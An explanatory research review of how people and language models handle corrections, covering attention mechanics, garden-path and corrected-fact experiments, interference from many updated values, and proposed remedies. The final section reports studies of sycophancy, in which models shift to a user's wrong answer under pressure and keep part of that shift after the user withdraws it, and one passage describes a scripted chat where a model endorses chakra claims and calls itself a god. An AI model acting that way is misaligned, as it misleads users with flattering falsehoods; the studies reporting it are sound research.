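In the first experiment, only retractions from trustworthy sources had a reliable effect, and the source's expertise made no difference. Guillory and Geraci found the same pattern in 2013 with a story about a politician accused of taking a bribe. The second experiment did not replicate the benefit of trustworthiness. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating every message for credibility made the students sceptical of all retractions. In the waterworks experiment, a credible source lowered agreement with the retracted claim by about 0.6 standard deviations among people who knew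 in advance that the source was credible. The sources in that experiment differed in both honesty and competence, so the result does not show which mattered.

A retraction's source may also matter less than its content. Ecker and Antonio used single-sentence retractions without supporting arguments, and they note that retractions this terse are relatively ineffective. The effect of even a good correction fades, so Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest repeating the correction.

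### Does repeating the falsehood backfire?

A retraction usually has to mention the claim it withdraws, just as a user who revokes a rule for an AI assistant usually has to name the rule. Each mention makes the claim more familiar, and people are more inclined to believe statements that feel familiar. Psychologists therefore worried about a familiarity backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the falsehood more strongly than if they had seen no correction. Another worry was that correcting political claims would provoke people into defending their side. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

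Later research has made most psychologists doubt that either effect is common. Wood and Porter (2019) tested more than 10,000 participants on 52 issues and found no political backfire. On familiarity, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found that retractions worked better when they repeated the false claim. Sanderson and colleagues explain that this is probably because seeing the claim and its correction together helps readers notice the conflict and update their understanding.

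Every correction in the month-long study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues repeated the false statement. Belief typically returned only part of the way to its original level, whereas a backfire would have raised it past that level, giving a b above 1. Belief in corrected falsehoods rebounded more than belief in confirmed facts faded, as would be expected if familiarity were driving the rebound, but the difference shrank greatly when the researchers compared statements that people had believed equally at the start.

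There are some exceptions. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, students relied on the false claim slightly more after a retraction from an untrustworthy source than after no retraction, though the difference was borderline significant. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* concludes that bringing the falsehood to mind can help or hinder memory. Such studies measure what people remember, and *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* points out that they cannot detect a familiarity backfire, which would require belief ratings for every statement participants saw.

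Forgetting the correction seems to be a greater danger than hearing the falsehood again. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, 57% of the participants who believed the corrected falsehoods after a month thought the experimenters had presented those claims as true.

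## How a language model processes a correction

Language models seldom forget a correction as people do, because it usually stays in the context beside the statement that it cancels.

### Why later text cannot change earlier states

A model passes each piece of text through a series of layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for the piece, known as a query, a key and a value. The keys and values are the stored states that later text can draw on. To decide how much to take from each position, the model multiplies the query at the current position by the key of every position so far, which gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and averages the values:

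weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions so far

result = sum of (weight of j × value of j)

Suppose that, for the meeting a user moved from Thursday to Monday, "Monday" scores 2, "Thursday" scores 1 and no other words are involved. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, so the old day still supplies more than a quarter of the mixture. A higher score for "Monday" would shrink that share, but the formula never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Real models repeat the calculation in many parallel units, called attention heads, in every layer, and a word with a large weight in one head can have almost none in another.

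In the lowest layer, the states for "Thursday" depend only on the word itself. In each higher layer, they depend on results from the layer below, at that position and earlier ones. Later text doesn't affect them, so they are the same whether the text ends at "Thursday" or continues with a correction. Pustovit (2026) proves this in *Knowledge Packs* and also reports a test on two models. Each model first read background facts and a question together. It then read only the question, using states for the facts that Pustovit had computed in advance. The outputs were identical for all 700 questions.

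If the user changes "Thursday" to "Monday" in the original message instead of adding a correction below it, the model has to recompute every state from that word onwards.

Some recent models are a partial exception. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) describes hybrid models, in which some layers keep one summary of fixed size instead of separate states for each piece of text. The model updates this summary as it reads:

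new summary = transformed old summary + contribution of the new piece

A correction can therefore overwrite part of what the summary held about Thursday. But hybrid models, which include Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 according to *PrefixChain* (2026), also have ordinary attention layers, where the states for "Thursday" remain unchanged and available. *Tandem* (2026) reports that 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-4B are ordinary attention layers. The experiments on internal states described below used models with only ordinary attention, so their results may not carry over to hybrids.

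### How old text reaches a new answer

Old text can influence an answer directly, if the model attends to its stored states while answering. It can also influence the answer indirectly, through the states of text that came after it. Suppose the original message mentioned Thursday, and the assistant replied, "Noted, I'll have the slides ready by Wednesday." The model computed the states for that reply with "Thursday" in its context, so they carry information about Thursday even if no later token attends to the word itself.

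Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, describe both routes and point out that a later instruction to ignore something can only compete with the stored states. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 822 questions about long documents, into which they had inserted a misleading passage. They had selected questions that the model answered correctly without the passage and wrongly with it. When they told the model to ignore the passage, it still answered 625 of the questions wrongly, and 62% of these errors relied on the passage. (The instruction quoted the passage in full, which may have made it harder to ignore.)

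They also deleted the passage's stored states but kept those of the text that followed. The model then answered 329 questions wrongly, and about half of these errors still relied on the deleted passage. Since the passage's states were gone, its influence must have come through the later text's states. Only recomputing those states as well makes the context equivalent to one that never contained the passage.

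### Updating when the question arrives

A correction can still succeed. The architecture allows a model to compute a complete, updated representation of the situation when it reads the correction and rely on that from then on. It also allows the model to leave its earlier representations as they were and take the correction into account only when it answers. Experiments on simple changes of fact suggest that models mostly do the latter.

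In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave four Gemma and Llama models short texts. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, the contents are swapped, and the model must say what is in Box R. To find out where the answer came from, they used activation patching. This involves running a model on two texts that differ in one detail, copying the internal states at chosen positions from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes to match. If it does, the copied states carry that detail.

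The models retrieved the word "sock" from where the text first mentioned it, and they mostly identified the relevant box after reading the question. They did not build a new set of records after the swap. Gemma-2-9B answered these questions perfectly, so a model can evidently handle an update well without replacing the original information.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion with longer sequences of changes. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal states. At the end of the question, probes on CodeLlama-13B detected whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but identified where each mentioned object was with less than 30% accuracy. The model had apparently gathered only the information needed to answer the question.

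Tang and colleagues also studied sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", which, like retractions, cancel something without replacing it. The model marks the object in the removal sentence, and this mark makes the model less likely to name the object later. But the mark is not tied to a particular box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the contents of Box 3 should not change. CodeLlama-13B omitted the object from the contents of its actual box in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in about 60% to 66% of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused them.

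A model can also store the right information without using it in its answer. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) examined cases where models gave an outdated value after repeated updates. Probes trained to identify the current value gave it an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The models had evidently stored the current value even though they answered with an old one.

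### Sentences that correct themselves

Ding's study provides the most detailed evidence on whether models keep using states computed before a correction, and most of that evidence concerns grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader at first thinks the man hunted the deer. The word "ran" then shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader to an analysis they have to abandon. Such a sentence is useful here because a model computes its states for "the deer" before "ran" arrives, so those states reflect the wrong analysis.

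If that analysis still has an influence, it should affect how the model continues a new sentence. Ding therefore followed each garden-path sentence with an unrelated fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby" and compared two ways of punctuating it. A comma after "baby" makes the baby the object of "washed", while a comma after "washed" makes it the start of a new clause. The measure is

L = log P(comma after "baby") − log P(comma after "washed")

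This is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. Adding x nats multiplies the odds by e to the power of x, so 0.7 nats roughly doubles them and 2.3 nats multiplies them by ten.

A higher L after a garden-path sentence could have other causes. The missing comma might affect the model's own use of commas, or the verb "hunted" might lead it to predict objects. Ding used four versions of each sentence to separate these influences.

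| | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb that cannot | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Only the version at the top left misleads the reader. What Ding calls the residue of the abandoned analysis is

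residue = (hunted without comma − slept without comma) − (hunted with comma − slept with comma)

where each term is the average L after that version. The two sentences within each bracket have the same punctuation, and both brackets contain the same two verbs, so neither a comma nor a verb can produce the residue alone.

Ding tested 24 open-weight models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The main test covered 22 of them and used 93 sets of sentences. The residue was positive in all 22 and clearly distinguishable from zero in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats, so the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of reading the baby as an object. Ding compared this with the effect of sentences in which the noun really is an object, such as "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods." The residue was 76% as large as that effect, even though the garden-path sentences rule out the object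 reading.

All 24 models showed the residue on sentences from an earlier study of human readers, with a median of 1.05 nats. Two of the models were tested only on those sentences. The other 22 were also tested on 48 sets of sentences that Ding had held back until the method of analysis was settled. All 22 showed the residue there too, but it was smaller, with a median of 0.36 nats.

To check whether the residue arises because the model learns from the missing comma that this writer omits commas after certain verbs, Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object. The garden-path sentence still had an effect 0.47 nats larger than this version, so about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could have been the object. The passive sentence "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" tests whether the word sequence "hunted the deer" is enough to produce the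 effect. This sentence produced a median of 12% of the residue, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B, so the word sequence accounts for part of the effect in some of the stronger models.

Ding also had 12 models continue fragments such as "While the nurse washed". The same contrast raised by an average of 5 percentage points the share of continuations in which the verb had an object. The change is modest, but it shows that the residue affects what models write as well as the probabilities they assign.

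### Which states carry the residue

After a garden-path sentence, the model can use its states for "the deer", which reflect the wrong analysis, or those for "ran into the woods", which it computed after the error became apparent. Ding used activation patching in nine models to find out which states carry the remaining influence of the wrong analysis. The patch replaced the states for "the deer" with those from the same sentence with a comma, where the model already treats the deer as a subject.

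Replacing the states for "the deer" left 37% of the residue on average. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it left only about 1%, though the uncertainty extends to about 22%. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left the residue intact on average and almost doubled it in the two largest models, as one would expect if these states normally suppress the old analysis. The results varied a good deal between models, and in Qwen3-8B-Base 71% of the residue remained after replacing the states for "the deer".

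Swapping states could itself disrupt a model, so Ding also inserted states for "the deer" that came from a different context but reflected the same wrong analysis. These replacements left 70% to 111% of the residue in the seven models tested. The drop in the main experiment therefore came from removing the wrong analysis, not from the swap itself. The models use this information mainly in their lower and middle layers. In two of three models, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers made no difference.

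The correct analysis also influences how a model processes later sentences. Ding gave models two garden-path sentences and measured how surprising they found the word that reveals the correct structure in the second. The more surprising this word had been in the first sentence, the less the model expected the wrong structure in the second. To test whether surprise was the cause, Ding kept the beginning of each sentence fixed and varied only the continuation. Greater surprise reduced the expectation of the wrong structure in the three models that had shown this pattern in the earlier comparison, and had almost no effect in the other two. A garden-path sentence thus pushes a model towards both the wrong and the correct analysis, and the result depends on the task.

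### A misleading comparison with people

Ding's experiment built on a 2006 study by van Gompel and colleagues, who had people read a garden-path sentence and then complete a fragment aloud. They gave the verb an object in 33.6% of cases after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the version with a comma.

When language models completed the same kind of fragments in writing, this simple comparison gave the opposite result for many of them. Garden-path sentences clearly raised the share of completions with an object in only 4 of the 12 models, and clearly lowered it in 7 of the 8 Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share fell by 17.6 percentage points.

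The models had started to write garden-path sentences themselves, which explains the result. Up to 29% of their completions after a garden-path sentence were of this kind, compared with at most 2.4% after a sentence with a comma. In such a completion the verb has no object, so the completion counts as evidence against the residue, even though the model is partly copying the omission of the comma. When Ding left these completions out, the comparison was positive in all 12 models. Without this control, most of the Llama and Qwen models would have appeared to show the opposite of the human effect. The people in the original study spoke their answers, so punctuation could not affect the count.

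Asking a model about the abandoned analysis is not a reliable way to measure that analysis's influence. After a garden-path sentence, models often answer yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", as people do. But Ding could compare these answers with the residue in ten models, and in none of them did the sentences that drew more yes answers tend to leave more residue.

### Corrected statements

A garden-path sentence never states anything false, so Ding also tested explicit corrections. The 200 texts came from ten templates, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Each text ended with a phrase like "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the old and the new value as the next word. The control text mentioned Thursday only as the day of the dinner. The pull of the old value is

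pull = log(P(old) / P(new)) after the correction − log(P(old) / P(new)) in the control text

In eight of the nine models, the pull towards the old value was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, so after the correction, the odds of the old value were still about 1.8 to 10 times as high as if the text had never linked it to the meeting.

A pull measures a change in the odds of the wrong answer, so a model can show a pull and still usually answer correctly. Suppose the odds of Thursday against Monday in the control text are 1 to 100. A pull of 2.3 nats toward Thursday raises them to about 10 to 100. If these are the only two answers, the probability of Thursday rises from 1% to 9%, and the model still says Monday in most cases. If the control odds are 1 to 2, the same pull makes Thursday five times as likely as Monday. Ding writes at one point that eight of the nine models "still prefer" a value after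 its correction, but the pull alone does not show this, because which value is more likely also depends on the control odds.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the odds of the old value fell to about a ninth of their level in the control text. Its base version, Qwen2.5-7B, had a pull of 1.35 nats in the usual direction, so the additional training that turned it into an assistant seems to have reversed the effect. The only other instruction-tuned model in this test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a pull of 1.79 nats. Two models are too few to show what such training usually does, which matters because the assistants that people correct in practice are all trained this way.

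### Direct and relayed influence

To trace how the old value reaches the answer, Ding set the attention between chosen positions to zero and measured how the output changed, a method called attention blocking or attention knockout. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which used the same method, warns that information may already have passed between the blocked positions in earlier layers. Ding avoided this by blocking attention in every layer. As a check, Ding first blocked attention from the answer to the correction, which raised the odds of the old value in all nine models, as expected.

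The table shows what happened in the eight models with a pull when the answer could not attend directly to the old statement.

| Model | Pull (nats) | Effect on the odds | Share of the pull left after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | × 5.2 | 110% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | × 6.0 | 164% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | × 8.8 | 134% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | × 9.6 | 208% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | × 4.8 | 112% |
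| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | × 3.9 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | × 6.6 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | × 1.8 | none (the pull reversed) |

In the first five models, the pull grew when the answer could not attend to the old statement, so direct attention may have helped them discount it. When Ding instead kept the positions after the old statement from attending to it, at most 21% of the pull remained in these models. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through later text, which in such short examples was mostly the correction itself. The model can attend to "Thursday" when it computes the states for "Correction: The meeting is on Monday", so the correction can also pass on the old value.

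Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B mainly used the direct route, although the figure for the 32B model is hard to interpret because its pull was so small. Llama-3.1-70B seems to have used both routes, since about half of its pull survived.

Ding had not predicted that later text would be so important. One experiment replaced the states of the old statement with states for the same words after the label "Mistake:". If the model read the old value from these states, the label should have weakened that value's influence. But 72% to 108% of the influence remained across the eight models. Ding proposed the relay after this prediction had failed, so the evidence for it is more exploratory than the evidence on garden-path sentences.

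A person correcting a model might only need to remove the old statement's stored states if the statement influences the output directly, but when the influence passes through later text, that text needs to be recomputed too, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

The test corrected simple facts, such as a day, a city or a favourite colour, using ten templates with only a few words between the old value and the new one. Real conversations contain more text that could relay the old value, but also more that could reinforce the new one. Ding scored the models on plain text rather than in the chat format that assistants use, and did not test closed models or any with more than 70 billion parameters. Most of the models tested showed a pull, but the results give little basis for estimating its size in a current assistant.

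### A critique at the end of a long conversation

A long conversation can change a model's internal representations as well as the odds of a particular word. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Gemma 3 27B internally represents whether an answer is true. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts. For each question, they gave the model both possible answers in turn and subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. A positive difference means the model's states still separate truth from falsehood in the usual direction.

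They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. For questions about the conversation's topic, the difference turned negative, meaning the probe now rated the false answers as true. The model's accuracy on these questions also fell from 78% to zero.

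Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to this conversation. The user reveals that the assistant was being evaluated and asks it to report anything problematic in its answers. The assistant says it reinforced misleading ideas and gives examples. This moved the scores for the questions about chakras a long way back towards where they started, but not far enough for the probe to separate true answers from false ones better than chance. The scores for the general questions, which the conversation had barely affected, got slightly worse, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

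The critique was therefore only a partial correction, even though it was explicit and came from the assistant. Lampinen and colleagues think the shifts in the probe's scores reflect the role a model is playing, and the scores do not directly measure what the model believes. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores flipped with each speaker. Science fiction stories that the model was asked to write changed the scores much less than the conversations did. The probe also reads the model's states after the answer is in the text, so the experiment cannot show that these states cause the model's behaviour. The test of the closing critique used only one conversation and one model.

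## Old values that compete with new ones

Some facts change many times in one conversation, leaving several outdated values in the context. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a hospital patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model that gives 128 as the latest reading shows what psychologists call proactive interference, where older values of an item disrupt recall of the newest one. In retroactive interference, newer values disrupt recall of an older one, as when a model gives 125 as the reading on arrival.

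Guo and colleagues use a simplified model with a single layer to show how old values can add up. In this model, the chance of answering with a value equals the attention weight on it. Suppose the current value's attention score is higher than that of each of k old values by a margin m. Then

probability of the current value = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−m))

With a margin of 5, the model gives the current value 99% of the time when there is one old value, 60% when there are 100 and 27% when there are 400. Real models have many layers and can learn to track order, so the formula only illustrates how a model that handles one correction well might fail after hundreds.

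### Forty-six items with up to 400 values each

Wang and Sun tested this with a stream of updates to 46 items, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". Each item received between 3 and 400 values. The updates came in random order, except that the same item never appeared twice in a row. The prompt named the items before the stream and asked for each item's latest value after it. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, and testing ended in May 2025.

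Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per item)

Accuracy therefore fell about as much between 4 and 40 updates as between 40 and 400. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect scores. At 400 updates the large models still did fairly well, but all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero. When the updates came in a fixed order rather than a random one, accuracy stayed almost perfect until the number of updates reached a threshold, which differed between models, and then collapsed.

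With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came just before the correct one. As the number of updates grew, models increasingly gave values from much earlier in the stream, and with the most updates they also gave values that had never appeared.

### Is the text just too long?

More updates also make the text longer, which could cause errors by itself. To control for this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length, with 125 or 350 updates for each of the 46 items, and varied how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it reported two items, but less than 5% of the time when it reported all 46. Length can't explain that drop, but neither can the number of old values per item, which also stayed the same. The control mainly shows that reporting many items at once is hard.

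In a more direct control, Guo and colleagues asked about a single item and compared texts of equal length with and without earlier values for it. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without earlier values and got worse as their number increased. Of its 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the right item. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters made some errors with 64 earlier values, but none in texts of the same length without them.

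Models vary a lot in how many updates they can handle, even with a single item. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on values that were words, such as moods and occupations. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy stayed above 95% up to 32 updates and fell to 81% at 64. Mistral-7B's was 44% at 16 updates, and Phi-3.5-mini's was 62% at 8. Storing the models' parameters at 4-bit precision, a common way to run them on cheaper hardware, lowered accuracy at those same points to 68% for Qwen, 37% for Mistral and 54% for Phi. The lower precision did not have this effect when the values were numbers.

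### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun tried five ways to reduce the interference by inserting text late in the stream or before the answer.

| Intervention | What the added text does | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | tells the model to forget all previous updates to an item | gain of under 10 percentage points at 100 updates |
| Focus | tells the model to pay close attention to the updates that follow | similarly small |
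| New session | says that the stream has ended and a new one is starting | little gain |
| Self-assessment | asks the model to work out which part of the text matters before it answers | no gain |
| Simulated exchange | adds a question about the current values and an answer to it, then starts a new task | substantial gain |

The forget instruction even made GPT-4.1-mini perform worse. It also changed which wrong answers models gave. In a test with 20 updates per item, errors clustered on the values just before the instruction, but only for items the instruction named. The instruction seems to have made the values it was meant to cancel more prominent. But some updates always came after the instruction, so a model that followed it perfectly would still have had to distinguish a few old values from the current one.

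In the simulated exchange, a user message asks for the current value of every item, and an assistant message answers with invented values. Another user message then announces new updates. With this addition, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45, though accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. Wang and Sun point out that the method makes the model disregard everything before the exchange, which is a problem if the task requires some of it.

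Reasoning before answering did not help much either. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that write out intermediate steps, and only one of these versions did better. Models that did the self-assessment could identify the end of the stream as the answer's location, but they were no better at retrieving it.

### Asking for the first value or the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar stream of 46 items with 3 to 300 values each, and asked models for either the first or the latest value of each item. Both questions followed identical streams, so any difference in accuracy comes from the question.

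Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per item to 3% with 300. Accuracy for the first value also started at 94% but fell only to 25%. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A perfect score is about 188. All 39 models with complete results scored lower for the latest value than for the first. The average scores were 85 and 155, but the gap varied widely between models.

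| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 139.8 | 126.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

When the model got the latest value wrong, it gave an older value of the same item 56% of the time and no value 42.5% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the errors were values that had never appeared, so Chattaraj and Raj did not find the growth in invented answers that Wang and Sun reported.

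The studies also disagree about which old values models tend to give by mistake. Chattaraj and Raj found that with few updates the wrong answers came mostly from early in the stream, and they suggest that attention gives more weight to early text. But Guo and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave one of four old values, it gave the most recent one 81% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The two tasks differ in several ways, and neither study shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

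### Figures that do not fit together

Some of Chattaraj and Raj's published results are inconsistent. They write that recall of the first value got worse in every model, but their table gives o1 and o3 100% accuracy with both 3 and 300 values. In the same table, Llama-3.2-3B improves from 0% to 76% as values accumulate, which is the opposite of what interference would cause. GPT-5 scores 186.4, but with 38% accuracy at 300 values, it could have scored at most about 182, even if it had been perfect at every lower level. Five models from three companies have exactly the same score for the first value, 162.5.

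All these entries concern the first value, and the average gap between the two questions is too large to come from a few such errors. They are still a reason for caution about individual models, as are the scores of o1 and o4-mini for the latest value. Both scored 22.0, which is what a model would score if it were perfect with 3 values and got everything wrong from 10 values onwards. Such a sudden collapse could have a technical cause, such as answers that the scoring program could not read. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning models may be poorly suited to tracking facts that change, but these two scores are weak support for that.

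### Do larger models resist interference better?

Wang and Sun found that model size and maximum context length together explained 26% of the variation in resistance to interference across 30 open-weight models (R² = 0.26), and only size made a significant difference. They left out reasoning models because most of those runs took too long to finish. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in scores for the first value but only 6% for the latest value, and the 6% was not statistically significant.

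Chattaraj and Raj attribute the disagreement partly to their larger share of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Errors in their data on model size probably also contribute, because such errors tend to hide a real relationship. Companies often do not disclose their models' sizes, so many of the figures are estimates, and some are hard to believe. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are all listed at 2.5 trillion parameters, although the mini and nano versions are meant to be smaller.

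The Llama 3 models are a better test of the effect of size because Meta publishes their sizes. Their scores for the latest value rise from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, but the model with 405 billion scores only 57.2. Size therefore seems to help among smaller models, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two large models will do better.

### A remedy modelled on sleep

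Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, argues that instructions fail because they give the model no direct way to suppress old values, and proposes a change to the architecture called SleepGate. It is loosely based on the theory that the brain weakens outdated memories during sleep. One component looks for stored states that a later update has replaced. A small neural network then gives each state a retention score r between 0 and 1, which changes the attention score:

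new attention score = old attention score + 5 × ln(r)

A state with r = 1 keeps its score, while a state with r = 0.01 has its score lowered by 23, which cuts its weight relative to the other states by a factor of about ten billion. The full design also merges related old states into summaries, but the version tested in the experiments did not.

Xie trained a small model with SleepGate and compared it with an ordinary version on streams of values for a single item.

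| Values in the stream | Accuracy with SleepGate | Accuracy of the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

The first row makes these results hard to interpret. With only one value in the stream, no old value can interfere, yet the ordinary version was right only 8% of the time, so it had evidently not learned the basic task. SleepGate's large advantage in that row can't come from suppressing old values, so some other difference between the two models or their training must contribute to it. The model also has only 793,000 parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Even with SleepGate, 62% of its answers were outdated values when the stream contained 30 values.

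Guo and colleagues tested a related idea on existing models by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones, adjusting the strength to each text. In five models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, this corrected 84% to 95% of the old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. This is stronger evidence that competition for attention contributes to the errors. The method is limited as a remedy because a separate program must first identify the current value. That program could instead add a reminder of the value to the text, which worked better than changing attention in the Qwen and Mistral models but worse in the Llama and Gemma models.

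Suppressing old text can also remove something the model still needs. In an example from *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a message gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later message changes it to 18 with the instruction "use the earlier unit". When the researchers hid the whole first message, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers, in some cases because they left out the unit. When the researchers hid only the old number, all eight models answered every question correctly.

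### Newer models

Some newer models can handle hundreds of updates to a single item. Guo and colleagues gave models 36 texts in which an item had 256 old values before its current one. GPT-4o answered with an old value for 32 of them, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, answered all 36 correctly. This suggests that reasoning models are not inherently bad at finding the latest value, though reporting 46 items at once could still be harder for them.

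The same researchers found many more errors in a different task. They gave models a log of 2,048 operations, many of which moved parcels between 16 slots, and asked which parcel was in a particular slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both were always right when given the final contents of the slots. Guo and colleagues describe the wrong answers as failures to identify the current state, but that state does not appear in the log, so the model has to work it out from a long chain of moves. In one published example, Opus traced 210 steps correctly before making a mistake. With only 16 parcels and so many moves, most parcels have probably been in the slot at some point, so a wrong answer that matches an earlier occupant is weak evidence of interference.

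The latest models do very well when there are fewer changes. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, gave two models 20 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation, along with the relevant excerpts. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 20 correctly and GPT-6 Luna answered 19. Twenty questions are too few to rule out an error rate above 10%. In a larger test, the models revised plans for purchasing, scheduling and allocating resources after each of four changes. They were shown the current facts and their own outdated plan. Sol's new plan was completely correct in 100% of cases and Luna's in 99.4%. The text no longer contained the old facts, which made this test easier than a conversation where they remain.

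### From hundreds of updates to one correction

When a user moves a meeting from Thursday to Monday, the context contains one old value. The steep declines in accuracy after hundreds of updates are weak evidence of how often a model will get the day of that meeting wrong. They are more relevant to agents that read long logs in which the same quantity changes repeatedly.

A single old value can still cause errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the statements contained the newest answer and three unrelated facts, both models were right every time. Replacing one unrelated fact with an outdated answer lowered accuracy to 44.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% in Qwen3-14B, and in every error the model gave the outdated answer.

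However, the outdated answers were often true in the real world and the new ones false. One text correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training rather than on the earlier statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or the statements in reverse order. Ding's tests corrected meeting days and favourite colours, for which training supplied no answer, and most models still showed a pull towards the old value.

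## False claims that a user makes and then withdraws

A false claim about the world competes with what the model learned in training, whereas an outdated value competes with newer values in the context. The model may well have learned the right answer, but models often agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. Shnaidman tested whether models return to their original answers after the user withdraws the claim.

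### Three rounds of pressure

Shnaidman took 500 multiple-choice questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic fields. For each question, a program picked one wrong answer at random, and a simulated user argued for that same answer with every model. Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on both benchmarks, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

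The user starts with "I think the answer might be" and the wrong answer, then claims to be "pretty sure" of it, and finally says it is "definitely" the answer. The user then makes a half-hearted correction, suggesting that the model should "maybe" ignore the earlier preference. For the main correction, the user in the basic version gives a reset instruction to ignore the preference completely and answer from factual knowledge. All these messages and the model's replies stay in the context.

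Shnaidman measured the probability that the model gave to each answer's letter. He calls the residual influence on the user's wrong answer the hysteresis gap, after the physics term for a state that depends on a system's history.

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.081 in the clean context. The pressure raised this to 0.971, and the reset instruction brought it down to 0.343. The instruction therefore removed about 71% of the increase and left a gap of 0.262 from the clean context. Of the questions that the model answered correctly in the clean context, it got 39% wrong after the pressure and the reset.

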